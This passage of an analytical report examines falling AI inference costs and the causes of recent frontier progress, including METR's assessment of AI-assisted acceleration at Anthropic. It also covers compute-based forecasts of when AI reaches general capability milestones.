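Caching avoids repeated work on text the model has already processed. At every step, an agent's software sends the model the whole history again, including instructions, files and earlier results. A server that has kept its intermediate calculations for that text has to process only the new part. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol as $2 per million tokens of new input and 20 cents per million of cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found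 that when the agent used little reasoning, cached input made up 90 percent of the tokens but only 27 percent of the cost. At the full input price, the same work would have cost about 3.4 times as much.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The check takes about as long as generating a single token, because the chip reads the large model's parameters only once. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the server accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). After the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and replaces the rejected token, correcting for the difference between the models. The text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

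If each drafted token has a chance a of acceptance and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, then on average

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens instead of one. The benefit shrinks on a busy server, where batching already keeps the chip's arithmetic units occupied.

Better chips make every model cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. It also reports that performance per dollar across all AI chip purchases has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. That measure counts arithmetic, but inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that includes both, in which capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while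 arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Performance per dollar may therefore have grown by more than 49 percent a year for inference.

Providers can also charge less without lowering their own costs. Within six weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Thinner margins save customers money but don't help a developer that runs its own models, since it already pays only the underlying cost.

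### Switching to a cheaper model

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with a tenth as many active parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. The smaller model is usually somewhat less capable. For example, DeepSeek's R1 needs 2.6 times as much arithmetic per token as the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from it, and scored 10 points higher on AIME.

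Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic than dense models with the same number of stored parameters. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of running open models on GPQA. Dense models were the cheapest way to get low scores, but they levelled off at about 60 percent correct. Above that, mixture-of-experts models were the best value. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, since the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had better data and training.

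Quantization shrinks a model by storing its parameters at lower precision, without removing any of them. A model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller model fits on fewer chips, and each chip spends less time reading from memory. Rounding the parameters introduces small errors, which usually matter little at 8 bits but grow with fewer bits.

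AI Frontier, an unsigned website, estimates that quantization, speculative decoding and better batching together let a chip serve 5 to 10 times as many queries as three years ago. If that is right, these techniques have about doubled the number of queries a chip can serve each year, in addition to the gains from better chips and smaller models.

### The price of a token

Most early studies tracked prices per million tokens because providers publish them. In 2025, for each of six benchmarks, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that matched an older model's score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and answered 33 percent of GPQA questions correctly. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 percent at 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI's fitted trend shows the price of matching GPT-4's GPQA score falling 40-fold a year. Across all the performance levels it studied,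 the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the fastest declines were so recent that they might not last.

The price per token can fall while the cost of an answer rises, because reasoning models use more tokens per answer. A model priced at $5 per million tokens that answers in 1,000 tokens costs half a cent per question. A reasoning model priced at $1 per million that uses 20,000 tokens costs two cents. Since reasoning models became common, token prices have fallen faster than the cost of an answer.

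Average prices also fall when customers switch to cheaper models. The average price American businesses paid fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). Some of that decline reflects businesses choosing weaker models, since frontier models' share of usage fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September.

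### The price of an answer

In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the cost of answering a question, counting all the tokens used. For each score on a benchmark, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach it. The five benchmarks were AIME-style mathematics, the first three tiers of FrontierMath, GPQA, chess puzzles and puzzles from an undisclosed game. Since 2023, the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. At that rate, about 8 percent of the cost remains after a year (0.53⁴), which matches the 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI reports.

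The cost of reaching a given score fell by 50 to 52 percent a quarter in mathematics and by 39 to 43 percent in the games. The rate depended less on the subject than on how long ago a model had first reached that score. On average, costs fell by 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reached a score, but by 32 percent a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would reduce costs 75-fold and 5-fold.

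OpenAI's o3 reached a GPQA score of 75 percent in spring 2025 at a cost of about 30 cents a question, according to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. That score is adjusted for guessing and means 81.25 percent of the four-choice questions were answered correctly. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold by Epoch AI's unrounded figures, far more than the roughly 47-fold fall that the average rate of 13-fold a year would give in 18 months.

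Emberson and Roodman suggest, but didn't test, that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from lower profit margins rather than technical progress. Developers may also train cheap models to do well on these benchmarks. Few customers switch to the cheapest suitable model every time a new one appears, so most save less than the estimate implies.

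Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They combined the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then fitted

log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × t

The logit stretches scores near 0 and 100 percent, t is time in years, and b₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. Among models that no earlier model beat on both price and score, prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. As in Epoch AI's study, prices fell faster for high scores than for low ones. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

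To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so competition should keep their prices near cost. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, which left a price decline of about threefold a year that they attribute to algorithms. They define algorithms to include better data and distillation, so much of this gain may be small models catching up with large ones.

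The same study found that running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Newer frontier models were larger or reasoned for longer, which more than offset the fall in price per token. On GPQA, scores rose only about half as fast when the cost of running the benchmark stayed the same. On AIME and software engineering, higher spending explained much less of the progress. Running costs now differ widely between models. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, one run cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with Z.ai's GLM, at October 2026 prices.

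*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures prices across the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. It adjusts the average price per token from January 2025 to July 2026 for the ability of the models on sale. This adjusted price fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent, while the price of individual models fell by only about 7 percent a year. Most of the decline came in a few months when cheap new models such as GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 entered the market. The adjusted price didn't fall between January and July 2026.

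Zhu's estimates per completed task don't even agree on the direction:

| Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The three rows use different versions of the statistical method as well as different time windows. The first version of the paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling, but Zhu later withdrew that result. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu applied them to all earlier months.

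Zhu's per-token result and Epoch AI's 13-fold fall can both be right, because Epoch AI assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu describes the range of models on offer. The per-task data can't settle the matter because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record prices. Epoch AI's figure is more relevant for judging when an ability becomes affordable on a small budget, if the benchmark represents the work.

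### How cheaper answers can become better ones

A developer or customer can spend the savings on more computation per problem. Suppose the budget is $10, and each attempt at a hard problem costs $1 and succeeds 2 percent of the time. Ten attempts give an 18 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the price falls tenfold, the same budget buys 100 attempts and the chance rises to 87 percent. The system can now usually solve a problem it usually failed before, using the same model.

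This works only if something can recognise the correct answer. The next table compares a perfect checker with one that also accepts 5 percent of wrong answers. In both cases, the system submits the first answer the checker accepts.

| Attempts | Success with a perfect checker | Success with the imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29% |

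With the imperfect checker, 2 percent of attempts are correct and accepted, and 4.9 percent are wrong but accepted. Only 29 percent of accepted answers are therefore correct (2 / 6.9). The developer can't raise that share by making more attempts, only by using a better checker or a better model.

Without a checker, the system can choose the most common answer. This helped R1-Zero on AIME, but it can also reduce accuracy. If a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time and scattered answers otherwise, a vote among 10 attempts is right about 35 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, that falls to about 11 percent, because the common wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote. Cheap attempts are therefore most valuable in programming and formal mathematics, where tests or proof checkers can reject nearly all wrong answers.

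Longer reasoning is the other way to spend the savings. If each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points to a score, a tenfold price cut buys 3.3 times that number. But the gain varies by task. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, more thinking raised the success rate on one bug from 47 to 99 percent when the agent had only the original bug report. With clearer descriptions of the same bug, the success rate averaged 99.6 percent. Most of the other tasks left little room for improvement. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varies widely and that using more tokens doesn't bring more success. This may be partly because agents use many tokens when they are stuck.

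Cheap inference also helps with training, because reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts at questions. When developers can afford ten times as many attempts at each question, the model more often produces a rare correct answer to learn from.

However, the developer of a new frontier model has to generate those attempts with that model, so its costs don't fall when a small model matches last year's best at a fraction of the price or when a competitor offers a discount. The useful savings come from chips, batching, speculative decoding and, with some care, lower precision. Updating the model also uses compute. If generating attempts takes 80 percent of the compute and updating the model takes 20 percent, making the attempts ten times cheaper lowers the total cost only 3.6-fold (1 / (0.08 + 0.20)).

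Using a cheaper model can greatly reduce the cost of synthetic data. *Same Context, Different Agents* lists output prices from 40 cents to $50 per million tokens, so a trillion tokens of synthetic text would cost between $400,000 and $50 million. DatologyAI's experiments suggest that a small, cheap model is good enough for rewriting web pages. But solutions to the hardest problems models can solve still have to come from the strongest models, whose costs have been rising.

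### Does thinking stay expensive?

Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagree about how long the extra cost of reasoning lasts. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), an anonymous blog post, summarises their exchange. Ord expects most gains from reinforcement learning to come from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every task, while developers pay for training only once.

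If a company spends an extra $100 million on training and the model performs a billion tasks, the training adds 10 cents to the cost of each task, and less if people use the model more. An extra dollar of reasoning per task would cost $1 billion for the same number of tasks, and that total grows with use. If most future gains come from longer reasoning, a company could have a very capable system that is too expensive for most work.

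Denain replies that the cost of any particular ability falls over time. He points to newer models that match an older model's FrontierMath score with much less reasoning. Later models can learn to try fewer approaches that fail, or may know enough to need fewer steps, so some of what one generation achieves through long reasoning becomes cheaper in the next. GPT-5's attempts at two-hour software tasks cost about $240. At the rates of price decline Gundlach and colleagues found, they would cost $24 to $48 a year later, although those rates come mostly from short questions and may not apply to long tasks.

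For the next advance, though, the rising cost of running frontier models supports Ord. A simple calculation combines the two trends. Suppose the cost of running the best system rises g-fold a year, while the cost of any fixed ability falls f-fold a year. An ability that first appears t years from now will cost g^t times today's frontier price. It then takes

extra wait = t × log(g) / log(f)

years to fall to today's price. With g = 3 and f = 10, an ability that arrives in two years starts at nine times today's frontier price and takes almost another year to fall back to it. With g = 18 and f = 5, the wait is about 3.6 years. Someone with a fixed budget would see progress at about two thirds of the frontier's speed in the first case and a little over a third in the second. The burden Ord describes would then be temporary for each ability but permanent at the frontier, and people with fixed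 budgets would fall further behind the best systems every year.

Demand could slow the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. Agents add to demand because they call a model many times for one task. Clubic cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the inference cost of a process run by agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models.

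## What has moved the frontier since 2024

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about why the best systems have improved. The first covers models released up to March 2025 and attributes 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to large amounts of training compute. The second finds that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

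### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released since October 2022. They compared the models' training compute with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU, and fitted

logit(score) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

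Here logit(score) is the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score), after a correction for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it captures methods that everyone shares. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is how far a single model lies above or below the prediction.

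The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores and the developer explains about 14 percent. The paper's main estimate of the developer's share is 14 to 18 percent, though it reaches 34 percent in some subsets. Almost half of the variation comes from differences between individual models. Nvidia and Microsoft, whose models in the sample are mostly small, are about 61 times as compute-efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

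Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15 percent, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table gives each component's contribution to the change in logit(score).

| Component | Best model (30.2% to 84.6%) | Smallest model above 15% (16.6% to 18.0%) |
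|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than all of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the formula predicts for its size. Among small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that frontier progress comes from scale, while better methods mainly let smaller models match existing abilities.

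### Weak points in the compute share

The paper's frontier result depends heavily on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for large proprietary models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their value for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest current pre-training runs. If their value is too high, they attribute too much of the improvement to compute. An overestimate would also make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, as it does in the table.

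The estimate also depends on the slope, β, which fell from 0.79 to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula only to the 61 largest models from major developers. Extra compute therefore seems to improve performance less among large models. The next table shows compute's share of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 under both slopes and both compute figures.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Slope from all models | Slope from large models |
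|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 115% | 68% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 87% | 51% |

Compute accounts for between half and all of the improvement by this check, which is rough because a lower figure for GPT-4.5 would also change the fitted slopes.

Estimated shared progress is also much higher among the large models. Their period term rose by 0.80, equivalent to a 51-fold increase in compute at the lower slope, compared with 7.5-fold in the full data. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so these gains are roughly 11-fold and 3.5-fold a year. The higher rate is close to Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold, and the lower rate is close to the older threefold estimate. The higher rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 61 models.

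When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, compute remained the main source of progress among the best models. However, that version leaves out large proprietary models, so it is a weak test of progress at the frontier. On MATH, a set of competition problems, compute accounted for a somewhat smaller share of the best model's performance, 73 to 75 percent.

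The "80 to 90 percent" figure also describes compute's share of the level of performance, which is harder to divide among causes than a change in performance. The formula uses the logarithm of compute, which has no natural zero, so the share depends on the starting point chosen. In the paper's calculation, compute's share rose from 77 percent for Llama 2 70B to 88 percent for GPT-4.5.

The 50-fold saving for the small models partly reflects distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left to imitate the original. The paper's figure for Minitron, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, matches about 100 billion tokens of retraining, so it appears to leave out the compute used to train the original model. That took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 did. The lower figure is still relevant for a company that already owns a suitable larger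 model.

The largest omission is reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When they included the models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, too early to measure how much the later growth of reinforcement learning contributed.

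### A better model from less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. This is strong evidence that the frontier can move without larger training runs.

The formula behind the ECI gives a rough estimate of the software gain. GPT-5 at its high setting scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. With Ho and colleagues' average return to compute, k = 0.168, achieving that gain with GPT-4.5's methods would take e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times the compute. Using the values of k for different Llama generations gives multiples from 16 to 106. Because GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the gain from its methods was equivalent to at least that large an increase in compute.

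Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated that o1's reasoning was worth around ten times the pre-training compute on the tests they chose. If GPT-5's reasoning was worth as much, other improvements would account for the remaining factor of about three. Some of GPT-5's ability may also come from GPT-4.5's more expensive training run, if OpenAI used the larger model's outputs to train GPT-5.

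One pair of models doesn't establish a trend towards smaller training runs. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training had been a small part of the total, so OpenAI could increase it quickly on a smaller model. Once post-training makes up a large share, increasing it further requires many more chips.

### The speed-up with reasoning models

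Progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using data from 2023 or earlier where it existed. It judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, worked best for the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

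The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of work. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

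Reasoning training, longer answers and greater use of reinforcement learning arrived within a few months of one another, so these trends don't show how much each contributed. They also don't fully separate the effect of software from that of compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pre-training. From that starting point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by only a third. An analyst who looks at the total would attribute most of the resulting gain to better software, although it came from a large increase in one kind of compute.

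Another tenfold increase would raise the total about 3.5-fold, so this way of speeding up progress soon becomes expensive. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute spending.

### METR's study of Anthropic

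Outside researchers usually have to estimate how much compute a company uses, but METR had access to Anthropic's own figures. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

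The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

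The data include three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR adds these newer models. They also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's large Mythos model, and then continued at the old speed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could see that pattern.

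The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's compute grew, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change. METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that number very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the faster progress, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these factors can't explain why it has lasted so long.

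Readers can check very little of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

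METR saw compute figures for many parts of training, which would help it detect a shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning like the one described above. But the public has to trust METR's judgement that no such shift explains the result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

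Anthropic has moved towards METR's view in its public statements. In August 2026, the company reported that its models had not reached a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. After seeing a private version of that report, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

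On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to declare the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, where Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met it. The two statements are compatible because the prospectus relies on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, but that makes the declaration weak evidence about what has already happened. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed.

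### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

Anthropic may have gone through the reasoning speed-up later than OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of blog comments, argues that the industry's faster progress in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, but their progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had a year earlier. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, the industry's frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't.

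METR's checks give this argument some support. When it included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

A late start doesn't explain everything, though. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the late start would have to be in the scale of reinforcement learning, not the method itself. METR also interviewed the researchers and examined internal records of efficiency gains, while nostalgebraist had access only to published scores. The two accounts overlap on late 2025, since METR also thinks causes other than AI were important then. They differ about why progress remained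 fast through 2026.

Larger models may also have moved the frontier. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos costs about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times larger. A company that moves to a much larger model brings forward gains it would otherwise have made later, and it can't keep doing so at the same pace. Such a jump could happen even if total training compute grows steadily, because the company decides when to use it for one big model.

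dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to separate the two effects. A jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. That would leave a real acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's 1.9. The redrawn chart contains few models and is not a formal estimate.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at other work. METR acknowledges both problems, according to Infobae.

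### How compute can dominate while software speeds things up

The regression measures how much compute contributes to the level of performance, while METR measures a change in the speed of progress. If compute grows at a steady rate, it can account for most of each year's progress without speeding progress up, so any acceleration has to come from something else.

Suppose progress was 1 unit a year and is now 1.9. If the growth of training compute still contributes as much each year as it did before, all of the extra 0.9 must come from software, meaning everything else that contributes to progress. The next table shows what that requires.

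| Compute's share of earlier progress | Software before | Software now | Increase in software's contribution | Compute's share now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.15 | 1.05 | 7-fold | 45% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 1.20 | 4-fold | 37% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.40 | 2.8-fold | 26% |

The two findings can therefore both be true, but the less software contributed before, the more sharply it must have improved to double the overall speed. If the paper by Mertens and colleagues is right about the frontier, Anthropic's yearly software gains would have to be about seven times as large as before. If software instead provided roughly half of the frontier's gains since 2023, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the increase would be much smaller. With the lower acceleration of 1.4 that METR found across all developers, software's contribution would have to rise 3.7-fold in the first row and 1.8-fold in the last.

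This is another reason to think the 80 to 90 percent figure is too high for recent frontier models. The figure is based on data from many developers before reasoning models became common, so it could still be roughly right for that period. Judging by GPT-5 and Anthropic's recent models, software seems to have played a larger part in raising the frontier since then. Software still works together with compute, because a larger starting model gains more from reinforcement learning, as Khatri and colleagues found.

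### Where the savings go

Better software raises the frontier only if developers use it in strong models. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips instead, which was part of the reason Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value in a day. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, at $5.6 million. That figure covered 2.8 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and excluded earlier research and test runs.

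Dario Amodei replied that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly on the existing trend. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he thought costs were falling about fourfold a year. A similar model trained about a year later should therefore cost several times less, and V3 was somewhat weaker than Sonnet. He expected the leading companies to use the same improvements to train better models.

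Spending has so far followed his prediction. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a company content with that capability could have cut its spending by two thirds each year, even without better chips. The leading companies spent more instead. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra spending, because investors were also supplying far more money over the same years, and companies might have built larger models even without better methods.

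Leading companies also use efficiency gains to make cheaper products. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which matched o3's performance on science questions at a far lower price, and GPT-6 Astra, which set new records. Anthropic's Mythos was also more capable than the company's earlier models, at about five times the price by Todd's figures. So Amodei's claim that savings go "entirely" into smarter models is too strong, although he was right that cheaper training wouldn't stop companies from building them.

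Models that need less computation to run can also help a company develop more capable ones. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and 40 percent for research and training. If a smaller model halves the computation per answer and demand stays the same, the company could move 30 percent of its chips to research and training, raising that share to 70 percent. If lower prices double the number of requests, serving customers still takes 60 percent of the chips, and research can gain only from the extra revenue.

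That revenue depends partly on which models customers choose. In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of American businesses' usage fell from 53 to 45 percent in the late summer of 2026. If usage means tokens and frontier models cost five times as much per token as the rest, their share of spending would have fallen less, from 85 to 80 percent. The best models would still bring in most of the money, which would give companies a commercial reason to keep improving them.

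## Forecasts if the growth of compute slows

To predict when AI will reach a given level of capability, a forecaster can multiply the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly gain in software efficiency to get the growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software becomes three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The forecaster also needs a curve relating effective compute to capability, and must choose the point on it that counts as reaching the given level.

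The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the ECI for its curve. In August 2026 it modeled the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year, and assumed that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. If those 15 points come from twelvefold growth in effective compute, a hundredfold increase adds about 28 points. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

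### A hundredfold rise in effective compute

If compute grows c-fold a year and software s-fold, the time needed for an R-fold rise in effective compute is

years = log(R) / log(c × s)

For a hundredfold rise, this gives:

| Compute per year | Software per year | Effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 1.9 |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 2.6 |
| Flat | 3× | 3× | 4.2 |
| Flat | 1.5× | 1.5× | 11.4 |

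The first row is close to recent rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute of notable models, and the older estimate of software progress is threefold a year.

The last row assumes that half or slightly more of the measured software progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from using known methods at larger scale. For illustration, if the advantage of those methods grows with the square root of compute, then quadrupling compute each year contributes a factor of 2, and new methods contribute the other 1.5. If compute stops growing, only the 1.5 remains. Nobody has measured this split for recent models. If better data produced most of the recent gains, as Anson Ho suspects, software progress might slow much less.

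The hundredfold figure is also only an example, because nobody knows how much effective compute general intelligence would take. Some older forecasts estimated the human brain's computing capacity and when AI developers could afford as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that these forecasts assume a link between brain-sized compute and general intelligence without demonstrating it. The best-known forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

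### What the forecasts mean by general intelligence

Forecasters also wait for different things. When the AI Futures Project writes "AGI", it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts two earlier milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
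- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and successful forecasters about a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This milestone requires less skill in each field than TED-AI does but allows no exceptions, so slow progress in one occupation could delay it for years.

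Other forecasts avoid the term and predict a time horizon. One month of work, about 167 hours, is a common target. An AI that reached it at 50 percent reliability would still be too unreliable for many jobs. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more.

### Tying software progress to compute

The table changes compute and software separately. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that the two would slow down together, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Their model has three parts, with growth measured as the yearly change in the natural logarithm:

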